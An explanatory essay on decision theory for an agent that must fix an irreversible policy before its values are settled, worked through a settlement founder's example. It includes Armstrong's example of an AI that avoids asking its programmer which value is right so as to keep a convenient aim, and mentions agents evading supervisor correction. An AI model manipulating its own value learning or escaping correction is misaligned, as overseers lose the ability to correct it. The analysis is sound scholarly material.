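# Guarantees for an agent that must fix its policy before its values are settled

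## The problem and the kinds of guarantee

An agent must sometimes make an irreversible decision before it has worked out what it values. Examples include writing the deed of a perpetual trust and drafting a constitution that nobody will be able to amend. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's beliefs and aims, usually assumes that those aims are already settled. London and Mohseni (2025) observe in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility presume an agent with a stable set of values. An agent without one can still prove some things about its options, though fewer than it would like.

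As an example, a founder must write instructions that will govern a large settlement project for ever, with no chance to revise them. The founder is torn between three value systems, V1, V2 and V3. An outcome might be better under V1 the more people live comfortably, under V2 the more the settlers discover and make, and under V3 the less the land changes. (Only the numbers matter below.) The founder leans towards V1 but isn't sure, and has four policies to choose from.

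| Policy | Score by V1 (credence 0.6) | Score by V2 (credence 0.3) | Score by V3 (credence 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build for the first aim | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| B: build for the second aim | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| C: a joint design | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| D: leave nearly everything untouched | 0 | 0 | 100 |

### What the table contains

A *policy* is a complete plan, with an instruction for every possible observation, so a fixed policy can still respond to news. Policy A might send the builders to the east bank of the river, then move them to the west bank if the east bank floods in the first spring. The founder need not write out each case, because one general instruction (do whatever best serves the first aim, given what you have learned) covers them all. But nobody can revise the standard that instruction sets for judging outcomes after the signing.

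"Complete" is an idealisation. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated its limits with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that one can always look before leaping in a small world, but a large world has some bridges that nobody can cross before reaching them. A settlement meant to last for ever surely belongs to a large world. Even in a small world, having to choose a policy before the first observation is a problem. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) calls an optimal policy "a very risky bet" because the agent commits substantial resources before it has any evidence that its model of the world is adequate.

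*Reflection* is thinking that changes or sharpens what an agent values, as distinct from learning facts about the world. If the founder hears that the east bank floods, some scores may change, but V1 is still the same value. If the founder comes to feel that comfort matters less, V1 loses support even though no fact about the river has changed. London and Mohseni illustrate reflection with an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange they have found. At first each sees two options, splitting the fruit or fighting for all of it. On further thought, each realises that only part of the fruit matters, the seeds for the arborist and the rind for the baker, so they have no reason to fight. The founder may have second thoughts of this kind too, but too late to use them.

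V1, V2 and V3 are the founder's *candidate values*. Each is a value system that the founder thinks may be the one to hold after reflection. A *credence* is the probability the founder gives to a candidate value being right. "Right" can mean true, if the founder believes in moral truths, or it can mean whatever the founder would settle on after thinking long and well. The arithmetic is the same for both meanings. But under the second, the founder's thinking might never settle on a single answer, and then it is unclear what the credences are probabilities of.

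Scores from different value systems need a common unit before they can be compared, and value systems do not come with one. *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives a small example in which an artificial agent must choose between two rooms. A utilitarian theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and a duty-based theory scores them 0 and 3. Weighted by the agent's credences, the left room totals 0.2 and the right room 1.2. If the duty-based scores had run only from 0 to 1, the right room would have totaled 0.4, so two thirds of the winning total comes from that theory's larger scale. This is appropriate only if the 3 reflects higher stakes rather than an arbitrary choice of unit.

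The *range scale* scores each column from 0 for the worst available policy to 100 for the best. Economists call this the zero-one rule, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* cites several of its critics. Amartya Sen pointed out that other scales are just as symmetrical. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. The paper tentatively argues for equalising the variance of the scores. It also proves that any such scale, if the agent sets it afresh for each decision, can lead to cycles across several decisions, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.

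The founder decides only once and so cannot cycle, but the scores still depend on the menu, which is what causes the cycles. Weighted by credence, A's scores add up to 63 and C's to 61. Suppose a surveyor then reports that D was never feasible. Rescaled over the three remaining policies, A scores 100, 0 and 0, while C scores 50, 66⅔ and 100. The two now tie at 60, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Some values fit the scale badly whatever the menu. London and Mohseni mention Kantian theories, on which treating a person as having a price violates that person's dignity. The range scale is still the easiest to reason with, provided one remembers what its zeros and hundreds stand for.

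*Regret* is a shortfall: by a given value, the score of the best available policy minus the score of the policy in question. By V2, policy A has a regret of 90. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies the measure to an agent much like the founder, one that must act while unsure which scoring of outcomes is the true one. Units cause trouble here as well. A policy with a regret of 1 has a regret of 10 as soon as someone multiplies every score by ten, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes, although this changes nothing about which policy is best. Dividing by the best score cures that and leaves another fault, because adding a constant to all the scores now changes the answer. *Proportional regret* divides by the whole gap between best and worst:

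proportional regret = (best score − policy's score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, whatever the units. On the range scale, the gap between best and worst is always 100, so A's regret of 90 by V2 gives a proportional regret of 0.9. Policy C has proportional regrets of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6.

Finally, a *mixture* combines policies in fixed proportions, by lottery or by dividing resources. An even mixture of A and B scores 60 by V1, 55 by V2 and 15 by V3. If the founder tosses a coin, those figures are averages over the toss, and the settlement will be entirely A or entirely B. If the founder splits the land, the figures hold only if half the land yields half the value, which may well not be true for a town or a university.

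### Leaving the decision to others

Policies A to D are *object-level* policies, which means that each aims at particular outcomes. The founder might prefer to write something else: keep every option open for fifty years, then do what an assembly of settlers decides. That would be a *procedural* policy, one that sets up a way of deciding later what to aim at. (It differs from D, which leaves the land alone for good.)

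Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about what should follow the arrival of superintelligent AI, argues for the procedural approach on the scale of a whole society. It argues that people in every generation have been confident they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants have found them obviously wrong. It recommends aiming for an intermediate state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many futures are still open, and people are able and willing to reflect on their values. A society can aim for this state without knowing its final goal, just as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still see the point of a good education.

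If such a procedure worked perfectly, it would score close to 100 in every column and solve the founder's problem. But the founder may not have that option. There may be no later body with the power to redirect the project, or the choices may not stay open. Once the dams are built, an assembly's vote for untouched land would have no effect. The founder also has to decide who sits in the assembly, what its members may consider and when they must stop. Any of these decisions can tilt the result towards one candidate value, so the founder still faces part of the object-level question.

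Whoever runs the procedure in the meantime may also distort it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an artificial agent that is supposed to learn its values as it goes along and can influence what it learns. Such an agent must already have some motivation, or it would do nothing, and its present values may give it reason to avoid a question or to ask it in a way that brings a convenient answer. Trustees who hold V1 and are in charge of convening the assembly could do the same. A procedure that is available but flawed can go into the table as a fifth row, with scores that allow for the chance that it goes wrong. Guarantees are most needed in the hard case, where that row is missing or has poor scores.

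### Why Ulysses is the wrong model

Most of the literature on binding oneself in advance concerns temptation. The standard example is Ulysses, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), an economic study of people who abandon their own plans, opens with this story. Strotz uses "precommit" to mean ruling out future options so that one's later conduct will fit one's present desires.

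Strotz's consumer gives less weight to satisfactions the further off they are. If the discount rate is constant, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, and the consumer carries out the plan made in 1956. With any other pattern of discounting, the plan that looks best today will generally not look best tomorrow, even though nothing unexpected has happened to the consumer's tastes or knowledge. Ainslie, in *"Eyes open" self-control*, similarly defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for something worse by one's usual standards when there is no new information about its value.

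Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes the attitude that goes with this: "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." Schelling would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, knowing he will want to watch it. In ordinary planning, by contrast, someone deciding in summer whether to book a winter ski holiday tries to guess their winter preferences and wants those to settle the matter.

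Ulysses binds himself because he trusts his present values over the ones he expects to have near the island. The founder must also bind himself in advance, but he has the skier's attitude. He would gladly hand control to the values that reflection would produce, but he has to commit before he can reflect. The usual defence of self-binding therefore does not apply to him. Strotz gives uncertainty about future tastes as one reason why people precommit as little as they do, and why they pay to keep options open. The remedy differs too. London and Mohseni credit John Dewey and James Tufts with separating weakness of will from uncertainty about how to reconcile one's values, which calls for reflection rather than more resolve.

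The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Schelling opens with Captain Ahab, who begs the sailors not to cauterise the stump of his leg while they hold him down to save his life. Ignoring his pleas seems an easy case of overruling a passing preference, but by the middle of the lecture Schelling doubts that anyone can say whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth. He concludes that siding with the Ahab who wants to live is only taking sides, which means that trusting one's calmer values is an assumption even in the case of the mast.

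The choice itself can also change the chooser's values. *Choosing for changing selves I* discusses what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls personally transformative experiences, which alter a person's values. A founder who moved to the comfortable town of policy A might come to hold V1 as a result. The table leaves out this effect, since its credences are the same whichever policy the founder picks.

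### Five kinds of guarantee

A *guarantee* is a statement about how well a policy does, provable from stated assumptions without knowing which candidate value is right. The least controversial kind is agreement. If one policy scores at least as high as another by every candidate value, and higher by some, the founder can drop the other. This rules out the even mixture of A and B, since C matches it by V1 and beats it by V2 and V3, but it rules out none of the four policies in the table. A policy can also be best on average, with the highest credence-weighted score, as A is here. A worst-case floor is a score that the policy reaches whichever candidate value is right, such as 40 for C. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that an agent with no way of learning its true objective loses at least half the value at stake in the worst case. The founder could instead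 let each candidate value govern a share of the land. Or the founder could limit how far the project may depart from a *baseline*, a familiar way of acting whose harms people know to be tolerable, such as the way earlier settlements ran.

All of these guarantees are conditional. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni list what the proof needs: the agent's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states it is learning about, the agent must stay consistent over time, and its probabilities must be mathematically well behaved. If a condition is relaxed, the result can fail. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that when someone acquires information, the way others respond can leave people worse off. This is not a reason to reject Good's theorem, but anyone who relies on it has to check its conditions first.

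The founder should likewise ask what each guarantee assumes. The average depends on the credences and the scale, and the surveyor's report about D was enough to erase A's lead. Agreement requires a list of candidate values that includes the right one and a correct ranking of the policies by each, but no credences or common scale. The floor requires the same list, plus scores that can be compared across columns. Shares are worth little if the land does not divide well or if one party can later seize another's part, and a baseline protects only against harms it does not already include. All five also assume that the founder must sign now, though a founder who could wait might do better than any of them guarantees.

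## Deciding whether the commitment must be made now

A commitment is forced when waiting would lose more than further thought could gain, and hasty when waiting would lose less. The founder's table gives a first estimate of that gain. Signing now yields at best 63 on average, policy A's credence-weighted score. If the founder first found out which candidate value was right, he could sign the best policy for it and score 100 whatever the answer. Reflection can therefore add up to 37 points on average, provided that it identifies the right value and the choice is still open when it ends.

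### Free information about facts

Good's theorem concerns facts, and a small example shows why free evidence about them can't hurt on average. Suppose the founder is sure of V1 and only has to choose a bank of the river. The east bank scores 80 if it stays dry and 20 if it floods, with even chances, so it averages 50. The west bank scores 60 either way. Without more evidence, he chooses west and gets 60. If a free survey told him whether the east bank would flood, he would choose east when it would stay dry and west when it would flood, for an average of 70.

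Without the survey, he gets the highest average score that any single option offers, while with it he can choose the best option for each result and gets the average of those best scores. The average with the survey can't be lower, because he could always ignore the results and choose as he would have without them. But it can be the same. If the west bank scored 85, no result would change his choice, so the survey would be worthless.

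The same reasoning gives the 37 points if reflection works like a survey that shows which column of the table is right. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot took roughly this approach in the 1970s, treating a person's values as unknown and learned about from evidence. London and Mohseni instead model an agent that discovers that what it had thought of as one option is really several, and that it doesn't value them equally.

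### Splitting an act into finer acts

An agent starts with coarse descriptions of what it could do, such as "build a town". It refines an act by splitting it in two using a distinction it hadn't considered, such as whether the town has common land. The agent can't know in advance what it will find, but it can assign probabilities to the possible findings. Each finding consists of the two variants' values, u1 and u2, and the probability q that an agent who did the coarse act without refining it would have ended up doing the first variant.

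London and Mohseni impose two conditions. Their refinement reflection principle requires today's valuation of the act to equal the expected valuation after refinement:

value of the act now = expected value of q × u1 + (1 − q) × u2

They also require some chance that u1 and u2 differ, so that there may be something to discover.

An agent might value an act at 50, then look closer and find that it contains two variants, one worth 70 and one worth 30, and that the coarse act was equally likely to lead to either. The average is still 50, as the principle requires, but the agent can now choose the variant worth 70 and gain 20. It couldn't have counted on this gain beforehand. If it had thought it equally likely to find that both variants were worth 50, its expected gain was 10. The principle also permits a split that averages less than 50, such as 70 and 20, as long as other possible findings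 make up for the shortfall.

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is above it whenever the numbers differ and both have some weight. By the second condition, the two variants' values differ with positive probability, so the expected value of the better variant is strictly higher than the expected average. By the reflection principle, that expected average equals the value of the act before refinement. Since that act was already the best available, free refinement has strictly positive expected value, whereas Good's theorem shows only that free evidence does no harm.

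All of this gain comes from being able to choose between versions of an act that the agent previously treated as the same. Reflection doesn't make the act better on average, so an agent that can't act on the new distinction gains nothing from it. If the deed can specify only "build a town", and the builders will decide about common land, the founder may as well not think about common land. The gain also depends on which act he refines. If a rival policy is worth 75, he would still choose it after discovering that an act worth 50 has variants worth 70 and 30.

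### When to stop

Thinking usually involves some loss. When that loss is the same for each round of refinement, London and Mohseni prove that the agent should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least as large as the loss, then stop. If successive rounds have expected gains of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5, and each causes a loss of 4, the agent should do three rounds, for an expected net gain of 23. If the expected gain from the first round is already smaller than the loss, the agent shouldn't start.

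The rule depends on the assumption that returns shrink with every round. This is plausible for an agent that looks at the most promising distinctions first, but returns from reflecting on values don't always shrink. Suppose the first round has an expected gain of 2, because it only clears up some confusion, and the second has an expected gain of 30. If each round also loses the agent 4, an agent following the rule would not begin, even though doing both rounds would have an expected net gain of 24.

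A comparable result holds for learning facts. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study an agent choosing between a reward of known size and one it can only estimate from noisy readings. Delay is often optimal when the rewards are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is small. But the most that another reading can add falls quickly. In their example, where the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5, it falls from about 0.14 after the first reading to 0.024 after the eighth. Each further reading carries a delay penalty of 0.05, and even after allowing for the penalty for moving to the chosen reward, no reading beyond the eighth is worth waiting for.

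Rounds of thought probably aren't independent readings of a fixed answer. If they were, the founder could set a similar limit in advance. But a person who goes over the same arguments ten times doesn't have ten pieces of evidence, and one new argument can outweigh all the old ones.

### Dilemmas between two values

Refinement can also remove a conflict between values. Suppose the founder is comparing a town with scattered farms, leaving aside policies A to D. By V1 (comfort), the town scores 60 and the farms 45. By V2 (discovery), the town scores 40 and the farms 55. Each value favors a different option, so he seems to need an exchange rate between comfort and discovery. Then he notices that the town could be built with or without a university. With one, it scores 70 by V1 and 60 by V2. Without one, it scores 50 and 20. The two versions still average 60 and 40, but the university town beats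 both the farms and the plain town by both values, so he doesn't need an exchange rate.

London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of revealing such an option unless the agent is certain that none exists. They consider this a mild condition, and it seems to be one, but it already assumes most of the theorem's conclusion. An agent whose uncertainty leaves room for such a discovery has some chance of making it, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that chance is one in two or one in a million. The result gives the agent a reason to look for such an option before trading one value off against another, though success may be unlikely.

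### How reflection can go wrong

The reflection principle excludes the possibility that many people worry about most, that the founder will reflect for a long time and end up with worse values. London and Mohseni say they model the "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", not changes of preference like those that follow a transformative experience. A founder can't assume that his reflection will only make his existing commitments more precise.

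Suppose that reflection will leave the founder convinced of V1 with probability 0.6, V2 with probability 0.3 and V3 with probability 0.1, regardless of which is right. He then signs A, B or D, which, from the table, average 63, 45 and 10. His expected result is 52.3, which is worse than the 63 from signing A at once. If instead his conclusion is right in some fraction of cases and random in this way in the rest, reflection that loses nothing to delay beats signing now once that fraction exceeds about 22%. This threshold is fairly low, but it rises to about 55% if delay destroys a fifth of what is attainable.

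An unreliable survey would do less damage than drifting values, because the founder could discount it. Drift is harder to discount, since he judges it by the values he has drifted to. If he spends ten years among engineers and slowly comes to care only about discovery, he will look back on the change as moral progress.

The usual reply starts from the reflection principle. If the founder expects that careful thought would lead him to care less about comfort, and he trusts that kind of thought, he should care less about comfort now. Any further change is then, as far as he can tell, as likely to go one way as the other. If he expects the change but doesn't trust what would cause it, the principle doesn't apply, and he has a reason to avoid that cause or correct for it. So a foreseeable bias is no argument against reflection in general, but this reply doesn't help with a bias that nobody foresees.

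Manipulation can come from outside or from the agent itself. Armstrong illustrates the second kind with a deliberately silly example. An artificial agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask its programmer which value is right, but it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. It doesn't ask, because by staying undecided it can cause three deaths and score 1.5, with each death given half weight.

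Armstrong requires that no action available to the agent change the credence it expects to end up with. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must then believe it already, and gains nothing by not asking. But an agent can meet this requirement and still have a reason not to ask. Suppose it doesn't know whether it could make three cakes and one death or the reverse, and expects the programmer to say that the right value is the harder one to serve. Each value is still equally likely, so the requirement holds, yet asking would again lower the expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement to hold conditional on every fact. The stronger version removes the agent's own motive to avoid or distort the question, but it can't stop other people from giving false answers.

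How much outside manipulation harms the founder depends on what he is talked into. If the people around him would talk him into V3 regardless of the truth, he would sign D and average 10. If they would talk him into V1, he would sign A, which he would have signed anyway, and lose only the time.

The outcome of reflection could also depend on where it starts. Two founders with the same credences might read the same books in a different order and settle on different values, one on V1 and the other on V2. If the right value is a matter of moral truth, at least one of them is mistaken, and reflection is less reliable than it seemed. If the right value is whatever the founder would settle on, there is no single right value to find, and the founder partly chooses a value by choosing a reading list.

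This is a serious problem for reflection, but signing now doesn't avoid it, because the founder's present lean towards V1 also depends on what he happened to read first and who has influenced him. Unreliable reflection counts against waiting only if it would leave him worse placed than he is now. Readers who think that people mostly improve their values by thinking will want him to wait, while those who think that people mostly rationalise will want him to sign, and the theorems don't settle which view is right.

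### The value of keeping options open

The economist David Kreps approached the matter from the other end in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Kreps considered a person who first chooses a menu and only later chooses an item from it, and asked what it means if the person likes larger menus. The person's preferences must meet two conditions. Adding items to a menu never makes it worse. And if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings none either. Kreps proved that someone who meets both conditions behaves as if uncertain about their own future tastes. Such a person values a menu by taking the best item on it for each possible taste and adding up the results:

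value of a menu = sum, over possible future tastes, of the value of its best item for that taste

If the founder's three candidate values serve as the possible tastes, each weighted by its credence, the menu containing only A is worth 63. Adding B raises it to 93, and adding D as well raises it to 100. Adding C, the joint design, then makes no difference, because for each candidate value some other policy is better. Yet C would raise the menu containing only A from 63 to 85. So a compromise is no use to a founder who will be able to reflect fully and then choose among the other three policies. It is useful when he can't wait, or when he doubts that his reflection will reach an answer.

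Kreps's theorem describes people who want flexibility, but it doesn't prove that they should want it. Ulysses violates the first condition because he would prefer the menu with an item removed. The theorem also can't separate how likely a future taste is from how much is at stake if it comes about, because only their product affects the choice of menu.

Flexibility has a price in this setting if an irreversible step would bring benefits sooner. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out what an unspoiled environment is worth to a planner who may learn more about it later. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, present their model as a choice about a tract of wild land over two periods. Development can't be undone, and the planner knows its benefits in the first period but not in the second. A planner who develops now is stuck with the result,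 while one who waits can decide in the light of what turns up. The *quasi-option value* is the difference that learning makes to a planner who waits:

quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

By the same inequality that lies behind Good's theorem, it is never negative.

Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example involving a perennial wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They suppose that preserving its habitat has a one in four chance of bringing any future benefit, and they put the expected benefit at $0.763 billion, compared with $3.111 billion from development. A planner who preserves the habitat now can still develop it later if the plant proves to have no value, and the chance to find out first is worth $0.328 billion. Developing at once would therefore be a mistake unless its immediate benefits exceed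 those of preservation by more than that amount.

Their model assumes that what the planner learns doesn't depend on whether any land is developed. This is reasonable for the corn, which botanists can study where it grows, but it may not be for values. Perhaps nobody can find out how much a comfortable town matters without living in one. If so, a founder gains little by leaving the land alone and thinking. Wang and colleagues found a case of this kind, in which the agent got better readings nearer to the uncertain reward. It was sometimes optimal for the agent to move towards that reward even while the other reward looked better.

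A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself mean that the planner should wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined for business investments, which measures how much an investor gains from being able to postpone. In one of Traeger's examples, an investor can pay 1 now for a project that will return 4 or 0 with equal probability, an expected profit of 1. Waiting one period would reveal the return, but the price and the return would then both be multiplied by a discount factor. An investor who waits pays only when the return is 4, so waiting is worth half of 3, or 1.5, times the discount factor. Waiting is therefore better than investing now when the discount factor is above two thirds.

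Suppose the factor is 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.9, less than the 1 from investing now, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero and the investor should go ahead. The quasi-option value is still 0.3, because an investor who waited would benefit from the information. Someone who argues that the founder should wait because of how much he would learn is appealing to the quasi-option value. They would need to show that the Dixit-Pindyck value is above zero.

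It is hard to say how large these values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, reports few estimates. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to price benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggested a larger effect, with the chance to spend another year learning about the improvements worth more than three quarters of what respondents would pay for them. The chapter also points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

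### The price of waiting

For the founder, waiting followed by successful reflection is worth 100 less whatever the delay destroys. It beats 63 if delay destroys less than 37% of what is attainable. The same figure applies if the danger is not gradual loss but losing the choice altogether: he should wait if the chance of ending up with a score of 0 is below 37%. (A rival who seized the land might do something worse than any policy in the table. The score would then be negative, and he could tolerate less risk.)

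| Share destroyed by delay | Value of waiting and reflecting | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 37 | 37 |
| 20% | 80 | 29.6 | 17 |
| 50% | 50 | 18.5 | 0 |

These figures apply when the deed is a single decision. If the founder can sign some clauses and leave others open, he should decide separately whether each clause must be signed now.

The best-known argument about the harm of delay concerns a much larger project, the settlement of space. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. The local supercluster contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, humanity would lose over ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.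 On these estimates, speed seems more urgent than almost anything else.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, at least for utilitarians who want as many worthwhile lives as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, even if that fraction is a large number of lives, whereas a catastrophe could lose all of them. Reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

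The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, shrinking what Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the affectable universe. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, losing 37% would take roughly two billion years, so an agent with aims on this scale has plenty of time to think, as far as the receding galaxies are concerned. Other dangers would leave much less time. If each year of waiting carried a 1% chance of losing everything, the cumulative chance of loss would reach 37% in about 46 years.

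The answer is also quite different for someone who cares mainly about people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long a delay in building AI that far surpasses human abilities would be best for them. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that such an AI, if it went well, could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only alternative were never to build it, building it would lengthen existing people's lives on average even if the risk of killing everyone were as high as 97%. If safety research can lower the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but the best delay is typically less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

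These figures depend heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan, and they leave out everyone not yet born. They also concern time spent on making a technology safer, not on working out what to value. The comparison with 2003 is still useful to the founder because it shows that the same delay can lose very little by one value and a great deal by another. Suppose that waiting would destroy 60% of what is attainable by V1, because the people who need homes would be dead, but only 10% by V2, and nothing by V3, because the land would lie untouched. Weighted by the founder's credences, the loss is 39%, just over the limit, so he should sign now. If he moved 10 percentage points of credence from V1 to V3, waiting would lose 33%, while signing A would average only 53, so he should wait.

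## Separating what can be undone from what cannot

A deed usually contains many decisions. The founder's might cover the water rights, the route of the first road, what the settlers may build and who may amend the rules. Only some of these have deadlines, so he can often make the decisions that are due soon and leave the rest open while he thinks. The damage from a wrong decision depends on whether anyone can reverse it later.

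### Signing only what expires

In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study what they call *maturing decision processes*, which run in stages. At each new stage, the agent keeps what it knew and learns something more, but permanently loses at least one course of action. An action is *expiring* if it is available at the current stage but not the next, and *persistent* if it is available at both. Ending the stage, which lets the other expiring actions lapse, also counts as an expiring action.

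Three values determine whether the persistent actions can wait. *Now* is the value of taking the best persistent action at once. *Delay* is the value of choosing a persistent action now and carrying it out at the next stage. *Adapt* is the value of waiting for the new information before choosing. All three assume that the agent acts as well as it can afterwards.

information gain = adapt − delay

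The *delay loss* is an upper limit on what the agent could lose by putting off any one persistent action, so "now" exceeds "delay" by at most that much. By the theorem, if the information gain is at least as large as the delay loss, the agent loses nothing by restricting its present choice to the expiring actions.

This follows because, under that condition, "adapt" is at least as large as "now". Ending the stage is worth at least "adapt", since the agent can then take whichever persistent action looks best. Ending the stage is therefore at least as good as any persistent action available today, so at least one of today's best choices is an expiring action.

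Suppose the founder could still choose among policies A to D in a year's time, but the year would destroy 20% of what is attainable. As before, signing A now is worth 63 and waiting to reflect is worth 80. Choosing A now but starting in a year is worth 50.4. The information gain is 80 − 50.4 = 29.6, which is again the quasi-option value, and the delay loss is 63 − 50.4 = 12.6. The gain exceeds the loss, so the choice can wait. If the year destroyed half of what is attainable, the gain would be only 18.5 and the loss 31.5, so the test would fail. Liu and colleagues prove that in that case, restricting the choice to expiring actions loses at most the difference, here 13 points. They also show that the agent can avoid this loss by reconsidering only those persistent actions that beat the best expiring one.

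The founder has to judge an expiring clause by what he may want later. Suppose a landowner upstream offers to sell him water rights that only policy B needs. The offer ends at the end of the month, and the price would lower every score by 5. If he were going to sign A today, he should decline. But if he can reflect for a year without loss, he should buy the rights, even though his present favourite doesn't need them. His average score would be 95 with the rights and 91 without them, since C, at 70, would then be the best policy for V2.

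The researchers tested the idea on a simulated business that orders stock each week. It can order from a cheap supplier only on Monday, or from a more expensive one on either Monday or Thursday, when it has a better forecast of demand. Both deliver the following Monday, so waiting until Thursday to order from the expensive supplier loses nothing. They trained two groups of agents by trial and error, one that could use the expensive supplier on either day and one that could use it only on Thursday. Over 200 test cases, the restricted agents earned 132.5 more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.6 to 213.0.

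Removing options can't help a perfect planner, so the gain must come from making the problem easier to learn. A founder with limited time might benefit in the same way, because he has less to think about this month if he ignores every clause that can wait.

The benefit depends on losing little by waiting. In a variant where the cheap supplier had less capacity, the researchers added a surcharge to the more expensive supplier's Thursday orders. Once the surcharge passed about 0.54 per unit, the best plan sometimes required ordering from that supplier on Monday. At a surcharge of 3, agents that could order on Monday when doing so might earn more made 22.28 more than agents that always waited. Liu and colleagues also warn that the delay loss isn't zero just because there is no fee for waiting. If the founder leaves a clause about the riverbank blank, his neighbours may build there in the meantime.

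### What a reversible mistake costs

If someone can correct the founder later, there is a limit to what he can lose by acting on a provisional aim. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, proves such a limit for an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the one before. The agent follows any policy it likes for t steps, and a supervisor then switches it to the best policy for the right value. If the agent is certain to be somewhere from which it can get back to its starting point in k steps, then, whatever the right value is:

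proportional regret ≤ 1 − γ^(t+k)

The proof compares the corrected agent with a slower one, which behaves the same way for t steps, spends k steps going back to the start, and then adopts the best policy. The slower agent can't do better than the corrected one, so a limit on the slower agent's losses also applies to the corrected agent's.

Let V be the value of the best policy from the start, W the value of the worst, g = γ^(t+k), and E the reward the slower agent collects before it gets back. Its total is E + gV, which falls short of V by (1 − g)V − E. An agent that repeated this excursion forever would collect E ÷ (1 − g). No policy is worth less than W, so E must be at least (1 − g)W. The shortfall is therefore at most (1 − g)(V − W), and dividing by V − W gives the bound.

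With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 10% when t + k is 10 and about 63% when it is 100. With γ = 0.999, the bound at 100 is about 10%. Only the sum of t and k matters, so slow repairs raise the bound as much as slow correction does. If a step is a year, a founder who is corrected after 2 years but needs 98 more to take down his dams has the same guarantee as one whose error lasts 98 years and takes 2 to reverse.

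Turner gives an example in which an agent loses exactly this much. The agent starts in a state with reward 0. One exit leads to a state with reward 1, where it can stay, and the other to a state with reward 0.5, from which it has to return. If it takes the wrong exit and the supervisor corrects it one step later, its proportional regret is 1 − γ², or about 2% when γ is 0.99.

How long a mistake lasts hardly matters to a very patient agent. The thesis proves that if the agent can get from any state to any other, and only the long-run average reward counts, then every policy has zero regret provided correction eventually comes. A founder who cared equally about every century could accept a thousand years of error if it had no permanent effects.

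The guarantee assumes that the supervisor can correct the agent by giving it any policy, including the best one for the right value. Turner calls this optimistic, since an agent may avoid correction or get out of the supervisor's reach. An assembly of settlers would need both to know the right value and to have the power to act on it.

The bound also assumes that value depends on the state of the world and not on how it got there, so it gives less protection to values that depend more on history. If it is bad under V3 that anyone ever dammed the river, then taking down the dam and letting the river resume its old course doesn't return the founder to his starting point, and no value of k is large enough.

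### When the first move is irreversible

The thesis also describes a case in which perfect correction is useless. An agent must move immediately from its starting state to one of two others, and it can never leave the one it enters. The first is better under one candidate value and the second under another, so whichever the agent enters, its proportional regret is 1 under one of the two values. A supervisor who arrives one step later cannot reduce that regret, even knowing exactly which value is right.

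Turner states that no policy can avoid this, which is true of any definite choice. If the agent instead chooses by tossing a fair coin, each value has an expected proportional regret of one half. But whichever way the coin lands, one of the values gets the worst available outcome.

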